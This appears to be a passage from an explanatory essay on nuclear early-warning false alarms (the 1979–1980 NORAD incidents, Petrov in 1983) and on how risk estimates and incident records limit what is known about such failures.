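Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected an attack. They established within minutes that the alarm was false, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, reports that NORAD then built a separate centre for developing and testing software, so that test data could not enter the live system this way again.

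The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* links this alarm to a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A call woke him with news of a Soviet attack, and he was about to telephone Carter when he learned that the report was false. The date is doubtful because other accounts put the November alarm in mid-morning. The call may instead have come during the next alarm, in June 1980, which began in the middle of the night.

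### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The SAC controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared but soon showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

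The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and the radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent their readings directly to each post, and those readings showed no attack. The numbers in the false data fit no plausible pattern of attack and differed from post to post.

The cause was a faulty chip in a device that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

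Dual phenomenology could not prevent this error because NORAD combined the satellite and radar data before sending them through the device, so a fault there could look like confirmation from both. The direct lines provided the independent check. The randomness of the chip's errors also helped. If the chip had sent every post the same believable attack, the officers would have had only the direct lines to check it against.

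Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States came close to launching a nuclear war, and credit the people who evaluated the data. But GAO writes that the recent false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both can be true, since Soviet leaders might have reacted to American bombers preparing for takeoff even if no American intended to launch anything.

SAC had a lower threshold for starting engines than for anything that could lead to an attack. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of missiles, so one false display was enough to alert them. Starting engines is reversible, and it protects the bombers while officers collect more evidence. But even a reversible response can be hard to stop. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off as part of standard procedure after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

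Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then added automatic checks for message errors, changed the format of the test messages, and gave its own officers a display of what it was sending. SAC also raised its threshold by telling the duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct readings, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

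### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from satellite sensors, which indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence because missiles launched from the United States would not yet have been in range. Petrov found the number of missiles more informative. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds, so a report of five was much less likely in an attack than in a malfunction. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. He reported a false alarm within minutes and then had to wait for the radars to show whether he was right.

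Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. A second type of sensor can catch this kind of error, but only if somebody waits for its reading. David Hoffman reported in the *Washington Post* (1999) that Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even. If so, the evidence was far too weak for an irreversible response, but his yes-or-no answer did not convey how unsure he was.

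Petrov controlled no missiles, and nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. They might have waited to see whether radar also detected missiles.

### Estimates of the risk

No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch, so estimates of the risk have to combine the record with assumptions. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, examined one route to war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, and assumed that one in three would actually do so. He then gave such a crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave that use a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. The lowest values give

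3/50 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002,

or one chance in 5,000 a year, and the highest give one in 200. The historical count contributes only the first two factors. The last two are judgements, and they produce the whole of the 25-fold range.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled false alarms more directly in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They treated alarms as random events with a steady average rate, and estimated the yearly probability that leaders would mistake one for an attack. Their central estimates are around 1%, with an uncertainty range spanning a factor of more than 100. The result depends heavily on whether leaders could make this mistake in calm times or only during a crisis, when an attack would seem more plausible.

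The conference records don't narrow the range much. Even if each second-stage conference had a 50% chance of leading to a third-stage one, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four did.

### What the records leave out

Aircraft fly far more often than countries face possible missile attacks, but their most serious failures are still too rare to measure well. The Qantas accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. At 95% confidence, the true rate could have been anywhere from one in 5 million hours to one in a billion, so an owner estimating the false alarm rate from such a record could only narrow it to about a 200-fold range.

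Investigators also learn most about the failures that do visible harm. The data unit from Qantas 72 had already produced the same kind of spikes on the same aircraft in 2006, but the aircraft did not dive on that flight, so the fault did not lead to a detailed investigation. The ATSB adds that airlines often recorded a fault without noting which individual unit had caused it, so a recurring problem was hard to spot once the unit moved to another aircraft.

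NORAD kept no record of false messages from its computers and communication equipment before June 1980, although its staff thought there were two or three a year. Other alarms remain secret, especially outside the United States. The nuclear record is also selective because a false alarm that led to full-scale war might leave nobody to record it.

Even a complete list of averted errors would be of little use for estimating how often warning systems miss real attacks. No country has launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States or the Soviet Union, so nobody has measured how often either country's system would recognise one. American sensors detected missiles from a Soviet training launch in March 1980, but we still don't know whether officers would believe a warning of a real attack in time, particularly after weeks of false alarms.

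Hart and Goldwater also ask whether the officers, who quickly dismissed the false data in the June alarms, could have recognised a real attack that arrived while they were still confused by a computer fault. The safeguards added since then make a false alarm less likely to spread, but an extra check can also delay a true one. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, records that false events were still occurring. These events gave the officers more practice at rejecting warnings but no experience of accepting a real one.
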